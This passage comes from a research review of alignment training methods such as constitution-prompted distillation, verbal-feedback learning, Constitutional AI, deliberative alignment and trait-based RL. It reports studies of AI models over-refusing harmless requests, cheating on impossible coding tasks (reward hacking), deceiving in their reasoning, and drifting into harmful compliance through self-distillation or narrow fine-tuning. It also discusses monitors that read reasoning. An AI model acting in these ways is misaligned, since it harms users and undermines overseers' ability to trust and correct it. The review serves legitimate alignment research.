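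The first of the remedy's two stages trains the teacher not to become terse when the constitution is in its prompt. For general questions, the teacher learns to imitate the original model's answers. For safety questions, larger models such as GPT-5.4 write answers with the constitution in their prompts, and a language model picks the safer and more effective ones. The original model then rewrites these in its own style, and the researchers sample from the rewrites to match the lengths of its usual answers.

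In the second stage the student writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the new teacher scores their tokens using the constitution. The algorithm calls this score a "distillation penalty", normalises it within the group and feeds it into the usual GRPO update. The remedy therefore removes the separate reward model but keeps the penalties, so its success is not evidence that a model can do without them. (A hybrid version adds the reward model's scores back in. It was safer than the standard version on BeaverTails-V for one of three models and less safe for the other two.)

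The table compares the standard version with GRPO. SIUO tests whether a model notices dangers that depend on the situation.

| Model and training | BeaverTails-V safety | BeaverTails-V helpfulness | SIUO safety | VLGuard safety | VLGuard compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, plain distillation | 64.5 | 25.0 | 77.8 | 91.7 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, GRPO | 63.8 | 50.7 | 85.0 | 95.1 | 51.8 |
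| Qwen3-VL-4B, two-stage | 77.8 | 81.3 | 78.4 | 81.1 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 84.0 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 87.9 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two-stage | 90.5 | 93.3 | 79.6 | 83.6 | 94.6 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, GRPO | 78.1 | 82.8 | 32.9 | 76.6 | 97.1 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, two-stage | 84.2 | 82.5 | 44.9 | 83.3 | 96.6 |

Two-stage distillation fixed the loss of helpfulness and preserved other abilities better than GRPO did. On a test of mathematical reasoning with images, Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 74.8 to 72.7 with two-stage distillation and to 57.3 with GRPO. But GRPO was still safer on four of the six safety benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-4B and on two for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On VLGuard, two-stage distillation also lost about ten points of the safety that plain distillation had achieved.

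An ablation supports the diagnosis that the teacher caused the low helpfulness. With the original teacher, removing the constitution from 15% of the safety examples barely changed helpfulness (from 21.4 to 22.2). Changing the teacher while keeping the same data raised it to 81.3. However, the teacher is easy to overtrain. When the researchers trained it for five passes through its data instead of two, the student's safety score on BeaverTails-V dropped from 77.8 to 55.7.

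There is some reason to doubt the largest gains, because the language-model judges, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen model, had also written answers for the teacher's training. They may rate answers that resemble their own more highly, even after the rewriting. One published example that Wen and colleagues count as an improvement is also less impressive than they suggest. A user asks whether an object in a picture could promote drug use. The original model correctly identifies an anarchy symbol and answers no. The two-stage model calls it a small sticker or label, can't tell whether it is a drug, and advises the user not to touch or taste it.

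### How general the collapse is

In other experiments, plain distillation compares better with reward training. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, gave a safety policy to a teacher and had GPT-5.4 write requests that violate it. They trained on the requests where the policy changed the model's behaviour most. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of harmful requests and jailbreaks fell from 31.5% to 7.0%, against 7.5% for GRPO with a reward model that used the same policy. The distilled model also complied with 88.8% of harmless requests that look dangerous, and the GRPO model with 82.0%. Two other models showed the same pattern. Putting the policy in Qwen2.5-7B's prompt, without training, lowered the success rate only to 19.3%.

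These results conflict less with the pilot than they seem to. Wu and colleagues measured compliance with harmless requests and performance on knowledge and mathematics tests. Wen and colleagues' collapsed model also did well on compliance, and its losses were clearest when judges compared whole answers side by side. A similar comparison might have shown thinner answers in the PolicyAlign models too. It could also matter that the PolicyAlign models handled only text and that their teacher slowly followed the student during training.

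In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked at which tokens the student learns from. About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence, but 71% of those had nothing to do with safety. These were mostly punctuation, common words and changes of phrasing caused by the teacher's prompt. Much of what a student learns from plain distillation is therefore the style of a prompted model. Liu and colleagues then trained only on tokens where the teacher turned towards caution, such as "But" in place of "The". They also cut the student's answers short early in training, because the teacher was less able to steer an answer back to safety after a longer harmful opening. On Qwen3-1.7B this raised the safety score from 83.5 to 91.2. GRPO scored 83.7 and produced more than twice as many wrongful refusals.

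The choice of prompt also affects how safe the student becomes. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 30 refusal prompts and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They trained three models with each of three prompts, whose rates ranged from 9% to 78%, and in every model a higher rate led to a less harmful student. A developer can measure this rate before training. However, the rate measures only safety, and a prompt can make answers safe by making them short. Fu and colleagues gave the teacher a different prompt for harmless requests, to keep it helpful, but one of their five models still refused such requests more often than it did after off-policy training.

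All of these studies mainly test whether a model refuses the right requests. They do not show how a distilled model would act in the agentic misalignment test.

### Adding rejected answers and self-reflection

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) use a prompted teacher to give a model a whole character. They wrote 11 constitutions, for characters ranging from humorous and loving to malicious, and applied each to three small open models. Each constitution contains about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". One constitution, which puts human flourishing first, is based on the principle of doing what is best for humanity that Kundu and colleagues had tested.

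The teacher is a different model, GLM 4.5 Air, with the constitution in its system prompt and an instruction to embody it. Its answers become the chosen ones in preference training. The untrained student answers the same questions with no constitution, and its answers become the rejected ones. DPO then trains the student to make the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, and an extra term in the loss trains it to imitate the chosen answers.

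This step does penalize answers, including some that are not bad. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the original Llama 3.1 8B replies "I can't help with that". The versions trained to be caring, casual or poetic also decline, each in its own manner. If the original refusal were used as a rejected answer, training would make it less likely because it lacks the character, even though its content is fine. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers alone would show how much these penalties contribute.

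In the next stage, the model, which by now has some of the character, writes about itself in response to ten prompts, one of which asks for a long encyclopedia-style biography covering its beliefs and values. It produces 10,000 of these texts, along with 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on all 12,000, without using any rejected answers. This stage is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and restated its constitution as eight guiding principles.

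Maiya and colleagues judge the finished characters partly by which traits a model expresses when given a choice. The self-reflection stage starts from a model already trained with DPO, so we can't tell from the finished characters whether imitation and self-reflection would have been enough without DPO's rejected answers.

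## Learning from written feedback on a model's own answers

Written feedback, such as "this hides a risk the user should know about", concerns one answer, whereas a constitution in the teacher's prompt is the same for every question. A comment can name the fault, locate it and suggest a repair. A comparison of two answers carries at most one bit of information, and a score from one to ten at most about 3.3 bits. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" could both become a score of 0.8, although the two answers need opposite changes.

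*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much of the written feedback they keep, from the full text to a single number. The methods also differ in whether they make any responses less likely.

### One comment, three kinds of training

Suppose a user asks whether to replace credit-card debt with a loan secured on their home. The model answers, "Yes. The interest rate is lower, so you will save money." A reviewer writes, "This hides the risk that the user could lose their house."

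The model reads the question, its answer and the comment, then writes a new answer: "The interest rate is lower, but the lender can take your home if you fall behind." As in Constitutional AI, the trainer deletes the old answer and the comment, then trains the model with SFT on the question and the new answer, without penalizing the old one.

In self-distillation, the model rereads its old answer with the comment in its prompt, without writing a new one, and computes how likely it now finds each token. Suppose the probability of "so" falls from 0.80 to 0.10, while that of "interest" rises from 0.90 to 0.92. The natural logarithms of the new-to-old probability ratios are about −2.1 and +0.02, so training makes "so" much less likely and barely changes the probability of "interest". This turns the comment into small penalties and rewards for individual tokens within the answer.

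In reward training, a judge reads the comment and gives the answer 4 out of 10. If three other answers to the question score 6, 7 and 7, the mean is 6 and the normalised advantage of the first answer is about −1.6. Training then makes the whole answer less likely, including the true statement about interest. The score also doesn't show what was wrong, since an answer that exaggerated the danger could also have received a 4.

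### Imitating the revised answer

Revision is the oldest of these methods. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had a model write many revisions of a summary based on a human comment, kept the revision most similar to the comment, and fine-tuned the model on it. They reported that GPT-3, fine-tuned this way with only 100 comments, wrote summaries at roughly human level.

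A larger study did not reproduce that result. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 comments from hired annotators, and 100 of these were not enough to beat the model that had written the original summaries. The researchers suspect that their own comments in the earlier study had more often spelled out what the summary should include. The table shows how often people preferred each method's summaries to human-written ones with all 5,000 examples.

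| Method | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 22.5% |
| SFT on the original summaries | 27.3% |
| SFT on human summaries | 28.9% |
| SFT on revised summaries | 31.3% |
| SFT on revised summaries, then best of 64 chosen by a reward model | 50.8% |

A reward model trained on comparisons, used to pick the best of 64 summaries from the original model, also beat every method that used SFT alone. Comments and comparisons therefore seem to have taught different things. (Choosing the best of 64 uses scores but no penalties, since it doesn't change the model's parameters.)

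Much of the benefit of revising came from making a second attempt, a possibility that the experiments on Claude's rewritten advice had not ruled out. When the researchers told the model to improve a summary without showing it any comment, people preferred the result to the original 59.4% of the time. With the comment the figure was 63.9%, and with the best of five revisions it was 69.1%. The comment had a clearer effect on the share of revisions that fixed the main fault, which rose from 30.8% to 49.6%, or to 57.4% with selection.

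A model must also be able to use written feedback. When asked to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

*Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, a 2023 post by the method's developers, explains why the method could not simply replace RLHF. A reward model can score any number of new answers once it has been trained on people's comparisons, but revision needs a new comment for every answer. The developers hoped that language models would eventually write good comments, and Constitutional AI had already used model-written ones.

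### Keeping the comment during training

Luo and colleagues keep the comment instead of deleting it. Their model learns to predict its own original answer $y$ from the question $x$ and the comment $c$ that the answer received. In the ideal case it learns

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the answer draws that comment. Suppose the original model mentions the risk to the house 10% of the time, and a reviewer would write "clear and complete" about 90% of those answers but only 20% of the others. Putting "clear and complete" in the prompt then raises the share of answers that mention the risk to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or a third. The model can repeat the process by answering under favourable comments, receiving new comments and training on those.

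On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 27.0% to 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%. Every update trained the model by imitation, so bad answers received no negative weight. The researchers still used scores to find favourable comments and to choose problems on which the model had given both right and wrong answers.

This way of avoiding penalties has a drawback for teaching values, because the model also learns to produce the bad answers and gives them when the prompt contains an unfavourable comment. After the initial round of training, accuracy on one benchmark was 68.5% under a favourable comment and 17.1% under a scathing one. A model trained like this on honest and dishonest answers might keep both habits and show one or the other depending on the prompt.

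Approving comments also caused a feedback loop. Some praised answers for being concise, and the model wrote shorter answers in response. The reviewer then praised those for being concise, and training on them made the model's answers even shorter. Removing comments about length stopped the answers from getting shorter.

### Learning from what users say next

Self-distillation can train a model on written feedback without the reviewer supplying a new answer or a score. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a version that learns from feedback such as error messages. It learned reasoning tasks from fewer samples than GRPO did, and its advantage grew with model size. Weaker models could do worse than under GRPO, presumably because they made less use of the feedback.

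*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to ordinary conversations, treating a user's next message as a comment on the model's last answer. In one example, a user asks for YES or NO, the model replies that YES, water is wet, and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." When the complaint is in its context, the model assigns the unnecessary words a lower probability, and training makes the model less likely to produce them. The training signal for each token is the log-ratio used in on-policy distillation, with the user's message in place of the principles.

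The researchers trained four open models on 14,000 real conversations, which supplied about 50,000 answers with a follow-up message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote those answers, so the four models were learning from other models' mistakes. The table gives scores before and after training. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge overall quality, IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, and the last column covers hard mathematics and coding prompts.

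| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small. The conversations came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval, but by about half as much, and it got slightly worse on the hard prompts.

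When the researchers had Qwen3-4B imitate the same answers without the users' follow-up messages, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so the improvement came from those messages. The result doesn't show that penalties were necessary, because many of the imitated answers came from weaker models and had left the user dissatisfied. A fairer comparison would have the model revise each answer using the user's message and then imitate the revision.

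The benchmarks that Kleine Buening and colleagues report as alignment results mostly measure whether answers are useful and follow instructions, and do not test honesty under pressure or conduct in an agentic dilemma. The method also supplies no principles of its own. The researchers show that, under idealised assumptions, it maximises whatever the user wants, and in practice it adapts to users quickly. After the model had 200 interactions with a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 95% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model soon switched to the opposite style.

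A user could train away a principle just as quickly. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on comments may also learn to follow wrong ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users could reward evasive or misleading answers. They suggest putting principles in the prompt alongside the user's message, so that the model interprets the message according to those principles, but they did not test this.

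### Turning expert comments into a reward

Good comments are expensive when only a few experts can write them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used a small number of comments to improve a cheap judge, which then scored the model's answers during RL. Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with a copy of itself as the judge and Claude Opus 4.1 in place of the expert. In a second setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 in place of the expert.

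A weak judge works only for a while. As RL continues, the model finds answers that the judge overrates, and the expert's opinion of them starts to fall even though the judge's scores are still rising. Ye and Benton therefore alternated between the two. They trained against the judge for a few hundred steps, collected new comments on the current answers, updated the judge and resumed training. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

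$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{J_{\text{method}} - J_{\text{start}}}{J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{start}}}$$

Each $J$ is the average score the expert gives, and $J_{\text{expert}}$ is the average for a model trained directly on the expert's scores. For the stories, the full gap was 39 points out of 100.

One way to update the judge was to add example gradings, or a marking guide written from the expert's comments, to its prompt. With Qwen3-8B, this recovered up to 35% of the gap, or about 14 points, using 50 times fewer expert gradings than direct training. Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's comments recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer gradings, and the whole gap with 3 times fewer. With Haiku 4.5, fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer gradings, but better prompts did not help. They recovered about 35%, compared with 39% for the original prompt.

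The comments seem to have been more useful than the scores. A judge fine-tuned on the expert's comments alone did as well as one fine-tuned on both. A judge trained only on the scores stopped being useful within 200 steps of RL after every update. But this judge produced its score directly, whereas the others wrote out their reasoning first, so some of the difference may come from the reasoning. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a language model's comments are probably more consistent than those of human experts.

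This method gets more out of written feedback, but it keeps the reward and, because the researchers used GRPO, the penalties too. The experiment therefore shows that text can improve penalties, but does not show whether it can replace them.

### When approving comments make a model less safe

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that using only approving comments, as a developer might to avoid penalties, can make a model progressively more misaligned. They trained two open models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, on 20 harmful requests that both models initially refused or answered safely. The teacher was the same model given a short extra message, such as "Excellent". After every update, the student became the new teacher.

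The models gradually stopped refusing requests, including ones that were not in the training data. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, Qwen3 14B complied with 31% before training and 97% afterwards. Phi-4 14B's compliance rose from 26% to 94%. The irrelevant message "I like Owls" had a similar effect, while the control message "Do not help with my request" left misalignment about the same or reduced it.

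In the runs that reached 97% and 94%, the message came before the teacher's answer, so "Excellent" was not praise for a refusal. In the on-policy version, the message followed the student's answer, and compliance reached 47% to 57% with "Excellent". The researchers also replaced the fixed message with a simulated user instructed to accept refusals and give only positive feedback. This user thanked Qwen3 14B for its "clear and firm response", yet compliance rose to as much as 55%.

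A small effect can grow so large because the teacher changes. As an invented example, suppose that seeing the message multiplies a model's odds of complying by 1.2, and that the student matches its teacher in each round. Starting from a 1% chance of complying, a student with a fixed teacher stops at about 1.2%. If each student becomes the next teacher, the chance is about 28% after 20 rounds and 71% after 30. In the experiment, compliance did not rise with a frozen teacher, and it fell slightly with plain SFT on the 20 safe answers that the initial teacher had written.

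Approval is therefore fairly safe as a reason to imitate an answer, but its effect in self-distillation depends on how the model reacts to the words. At any point in an answer, let $p(v)$ be the probability that the model writes token $v$ next without the comment, and $q(v)$ the probability once it has the comment in its context. The average push on the student's own tokens is

$$\sum_v p(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)} = -D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

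which is never positive, however warm the comment is. If a comment changes the model's probabilities at all, some tokens must become less likely. Here these evidently included the openings of refusals, although nobody had criticised them. The models changed most in the first few tokens of their answers, where earlier research had found that safety training has most of its effect. Praise itself may not be the cause, since on-policy training with "I like Owls" raised Qwen3 14B's compliance to 73%.

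The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary training. The models trained on the same 20 requests up to 50 times, and the researchers reported the checkpoint that did worst on held-out safety questions, after excluding models that produced gibberish. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem on their own. Harmless requests that the researchers selected did, but they needed an already misaligned model to find them. The researchers tested only two model families, up to 32 billion parameters, though the effect grew with model size within the Qwen3 family.

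Kleine Buening and colleagues had found that irrelevant messages have almost no effect on training, and they used far more varied data, so their models may have avoided this problem. But their benchmarks could not have revealed it, because none measured compliance with harmful requests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' misaligned models scored as well as before on grade-school mathematics and on IFEval, one of the benchmarks Kleine Buening and colleagues used.

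## Rewarding a model for following the principles

A constitution can also be used during RL, where a judge scores the model's answers against it. The model being trained doesn't need to read the constitution. This use of a constitution relies the most on penalties, so comparing it with SFT on the same principles should show what penalties add. Comparisons that isolate this effect are rare because the model trained with RL usually also gets more data and compute.

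### The second stage of Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues published Constitutional AI in December 2022. Its second stage is an early example of scoring with written principles, and it starts from the model they had fine-tuned on revised answers.

1. The model writes two answers to a provocative prompt.
2. A separate language model, the feedback model, reads the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles, drawn at random. One principle asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
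3. The researchers record how probable the feedback model finds the replies "A" and "B", and rescale the two numbers so that they add up to one.
4. They train a preference model, which can score any answer, on 182,831 of these comparisons. They mix in 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still judge helpfulness while the feedback model judges harm.
5. RL trains the fine-tuned model to earn high scores from the preference model.

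In a preference model of the usual kind, the gap between two scores expresses how likely one answer is to be the better one:

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B)$$

Suppose the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.12 and "B" a probability of 0.03. The rescaled target for A is 0.8, and a preference model that fits it exactly scores A about 1.4 higher than B. A target of 1 would push this gap up without limit, and Bai and colleagues found that targets of 0 or 1 gave much worse results. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its targets came close to 0 or 1, because it usually settled on one answer while reasoning and then gave the other almost no probability. The researchers therefore kept these targets between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the score gap at about 0.4. Without the cap, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

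Crowdworkers judged the finished assistant much more harmless than the fine-tuned model it started from. They also judged it more harmless than an assistant trained with RL on human judgments of harm, though the test gave it an advantage. The crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explain their objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human judgments used to train the other assistant had probably rewarded evasion.

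The gain over the fine-tuned model is also hard to attribute to scoring alone, because the RL runs used about 965,000 additional prompts and the preference model incorporated human judgments of helpfulness. Another round of SFT on revised answers to those prompts might have closed some of the gap, but the researchers did not run one. However, they found the effect of RL so large that they stopped using context distillation, which they had used to prepare earlier models.

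With too much RL, the assistant became harsh towards users who sent provocative prompts and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them. Presumably the preference model had learned to score warmth highly, whether or not it suited the question. Rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers seemed to help, so the wording of the principles mattered even though the assistant never saw them.

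### Deliberative alignment

In December 2024, OpenAI described a method that teaches a model the text of the principles and also uses that text to grade the model's answers. Its post, *Deliberative alignment*, criticises methods like Constitutional AI for using the principles only to produce labels. A model trained on those labels has to infer the standard from many examples.

OpenAI started with a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The company had trained it only to be helpful. For each safety prompt, the researchers put the relevant part of OpenAI's policy in the system prompt, and the model reasoned about the policy before answering. A reward model with access to the policy filtered the results. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and used SFT to train the model on both the reasoning and the answers, which is a form of context distillation.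 They then trained the model with RL, using the same reward model to score its answers against the policy.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to take untraceable payments for an adult website so that the police can't find them. The user encodes the request with a simple letter substitution and tells the model, o1, not to reveal the decoded message. The model decodes it, detects the trick, recalls the policy against helping people break the law, and refuses.

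OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while also refusing fewer harmless requests. The other three models differ from o1 in far more than safety training, so OpenAI's ablations are more relevant. In the paper on the method, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) conclude from these that SFT on the policy-based reasoning provides "a strong prior" and that RL then refines the reasoning. This makes sense, since RL can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces.

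Later work has kept the two stages together. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a stronger reasoning model to teach a weaker one, with GRPO for the final stage. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) note that most existing methods rely on SFT over long examples of safe reasoning. They argue for RL because a model's reasoning can be unsafe even when its answer looks harmless.

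### Fifteen traits turned into marking criteria

In the largest recent experiment on rewarding good character, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) wrote short descriptions of 15 traits. Truthfulness, for instance, means staying with "the strongest supportable claim" instead of playing down uncertainty to tell a neater story. Corrigibility includes accepting correction or shutdown. Universalizable fairness means applying standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places. Some traits have little to do with morality, such as giving useful advice within a tight word limit.

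A language model then wrote conversations, each combining one trait with one of 12 domains, such as law, education or engineering. In one conversation about planning for bad outcomes, the user needs to install a risky firmware update. The model also wrote criteria for each conversation, covering what a good answer should do and which failures it should avoid. Its instructions called for conflicts of interest, competing values and uncertain facts, so that a blanket refusal would score poorly.

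The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. The first used OpenAI's standard mix of RL data, and the second used the same mix with 5% replaced by conversations about the traits. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the first model scored 0.406 and the second 0.607.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 tests from outside their own dataset, on topics including deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Sixteen of the tests are based on data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model did better on 14 of these, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, so the overall figure may overstate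 the effect on ordinary users.

As a stricter test of how far the effect spreads, the researchers trained another model in which the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health, then tested it on other subjects. It beat the standard model on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and scored 11.3 points higher on average across all 19. Higher scores in the table mean better conduct.

| Test outside health | Standard RL | With 5% health conversations |
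|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in the chain of thought | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

A model that learns to be candid about a diagnosis can evidently become less inclined to cheat on code. In the reverse experiment, the researchers left all health and science conversations out of the training, and the model still improved on tests of health advice. They acknowledge that the tests may share something deeper with the training, since honesty matters in both a doctor's advice and a programmer's report. They regard this as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits drive many kinds of good conduct.

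The evidence for such broad traits is modest. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment tests, the average rank correlation between pairs of tests was about 0.11. A single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. So much of what determines a model's score on one test seems specific to that test.

### What the reward contributed

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether the conversations alone could explain the gains. They trained a model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. On ten representative tests, this model showed no significant improvement over the standard one, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore depended on the scoring criteria, not just on exposure to hard dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues had found something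 similar without RL. Training Claude on conversations about the same kinds of dilemma had little effect until the answers were rewritten in a second pass to fit the constitution.

Scoring answers against written traits worked well in this experiment, but the control compares one reward with another, so it does not show whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same traits would work as well. The researchers could have tested this by training a model to imitate the best-scored answers, or answers rewritten to meet the criteria.

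Part of the improvement came from refusing more. On the alignment tests, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the standard model. In everyday chat, it refused 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.5%. A refusal is often the right answer in a test about deception or misuse, but it is weak evidence of how the model acts when it does carry out a task. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore also compared scores on the items that neither model refused. The trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

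That average includes the seven tests of the trained traits. On the other 13 tests, the average gain is about 0.06. The score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose by 0.218, but the anti-scheming score rose by only 0.002, and the score for not deceiving in the chain of thought fell by 0.003. On those last two tests, most of the apparent improvement may come from extra refusals.

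The result on coding also depends on how the researchers measured it. In a separate set of tests, meant to show whether a monitor could catch misconduct by reading the model's reasoning, the trait-trained model cheated on impossible coding tasks 47.3% of the time and the standard model 49.7%. (The monitor did at least as well on the trait-trained model, which is some evidence that the training had not taught it to hide misconduct.)

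The trait-trained model was no less capable, and it scored 7.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. That is a surprisingly large gain from replacing 5% of the data with conversations about character. The error bars in the main comparisons reflect variation between sampled answers, not between training runs, so some of the differences between the two models could be due to chance in a particular training run. This is less plausible for a pattern that appears in 44 of 53 tests and again in the health-only model.

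### Resistance to harmful instructions and fine-tuning

A disposition should hold up under pressure, so Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested their models with a prompt to play a careless medical adviser. The standard model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical advice improved both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model was harder to steer than the standard model only in the harmful direction.

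They then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. Earlier research had found that training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each score fell after this fine-tuning.

| Test | Model before RL | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
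| Compliance with OpenAI's model specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |

The trait-trained model learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread to other areas much less than it did in the comparison model, which had been through no RL. This suggests that rewards can entrench a good character, though Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They point out that any large amount of RL might make a model harder to change, whatever behavior is rewarded. Fine-tuning the standard RL model in the same way would separate the two explanations.

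### Imitation and preference training on Gemini

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 3 Flash comes closer to testing the penalty itself. The team had taught Gemini a set of positive traits by SFT, using answers that a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote with the relevant trait in its prompt. The team then tried preference training in place of SFT. The data pipeline was nearly the same, but each user prompt also got a rejected answer, written without the trait in the prompt. A critique step made sure that the rejected answer did not fit the trait closely.

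Ordinary DPO failed because it made the rejected answers extremely unlikely without making the chosen ones more likely. This can happen because the loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose training halves the probability of the chosen answer and makes the rejected answer 1,000 times less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to about 0.002. If training instead doubles the probability of the chosen answer and leaves the rejected one alone, the loss falls only to 0.41. The first outcome has a much lower loss, even though it makes the model less likely to give the answer the developer wanted.

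The team therefore switched to a bounded variant of DPO, which limits how much the model can gain in this way. This variant sometimes did slightly better than SFT, but the team found it harder to keep training stable and concluded that it was not worth using over SFT.

This is the most direct evidence so far that penalties add little once a model has good examples to imitate. Both methods started from similar prompts and trait-guided answers, and the four safety tests differed from the training conversations. But the penalties were weak. The rejected answers were usually ordinary replies that lacked the trait, not blackmail or fraud. They also came from the data pipeline, so Gemini 3 Flash itself might seldom have written them, and making an unlikely answer even less likely changes little. RL, by contrast, penalizes mistakes that the model has just made in training.

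### What a constitution judge changed, stage by stage

Khursheed and colleagues penalised a model's own mistakes and tested the model, gpt-oss-20b, after each stage of training. They first trained it on 25 million tokens of documents about its constitution. They then ran SFT on 5,104 examples, of which 2,052 were questions about the constitution and the rest were mathematics and coding problems. Next, they ran 60 steps of GRPO with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the constitution judge. The judge scored an answer 1 if it broke no rule and was helpful, and 0 otherwise. An answer to a mathematics or coding problem also had to be correct.

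GRPO turns the zeros into penalties whose size depends on how many answers fail. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. If 12 of them earn a 1, the standard formula gives each of those an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the other four about −1.73. If 15 earn a 1, the single failure gets about −3.87. As the model improves and fails less often, GRPO penalizes each failure more heavily.

After this stage, the models almost always chose the cheeses and American companies that their constitutions favour, which the original gpt-oss-20b rarely did. The preference for America also appeared in answers to questions that hadn't asked for it. When the researchers asked eight questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, a judge flagged 40.5% of one model's answers as subtly misaligned, compared with 1% of the original's. Most of the flagged answers were political, and Khursheed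 and colleagues think the judge was too strict about them.

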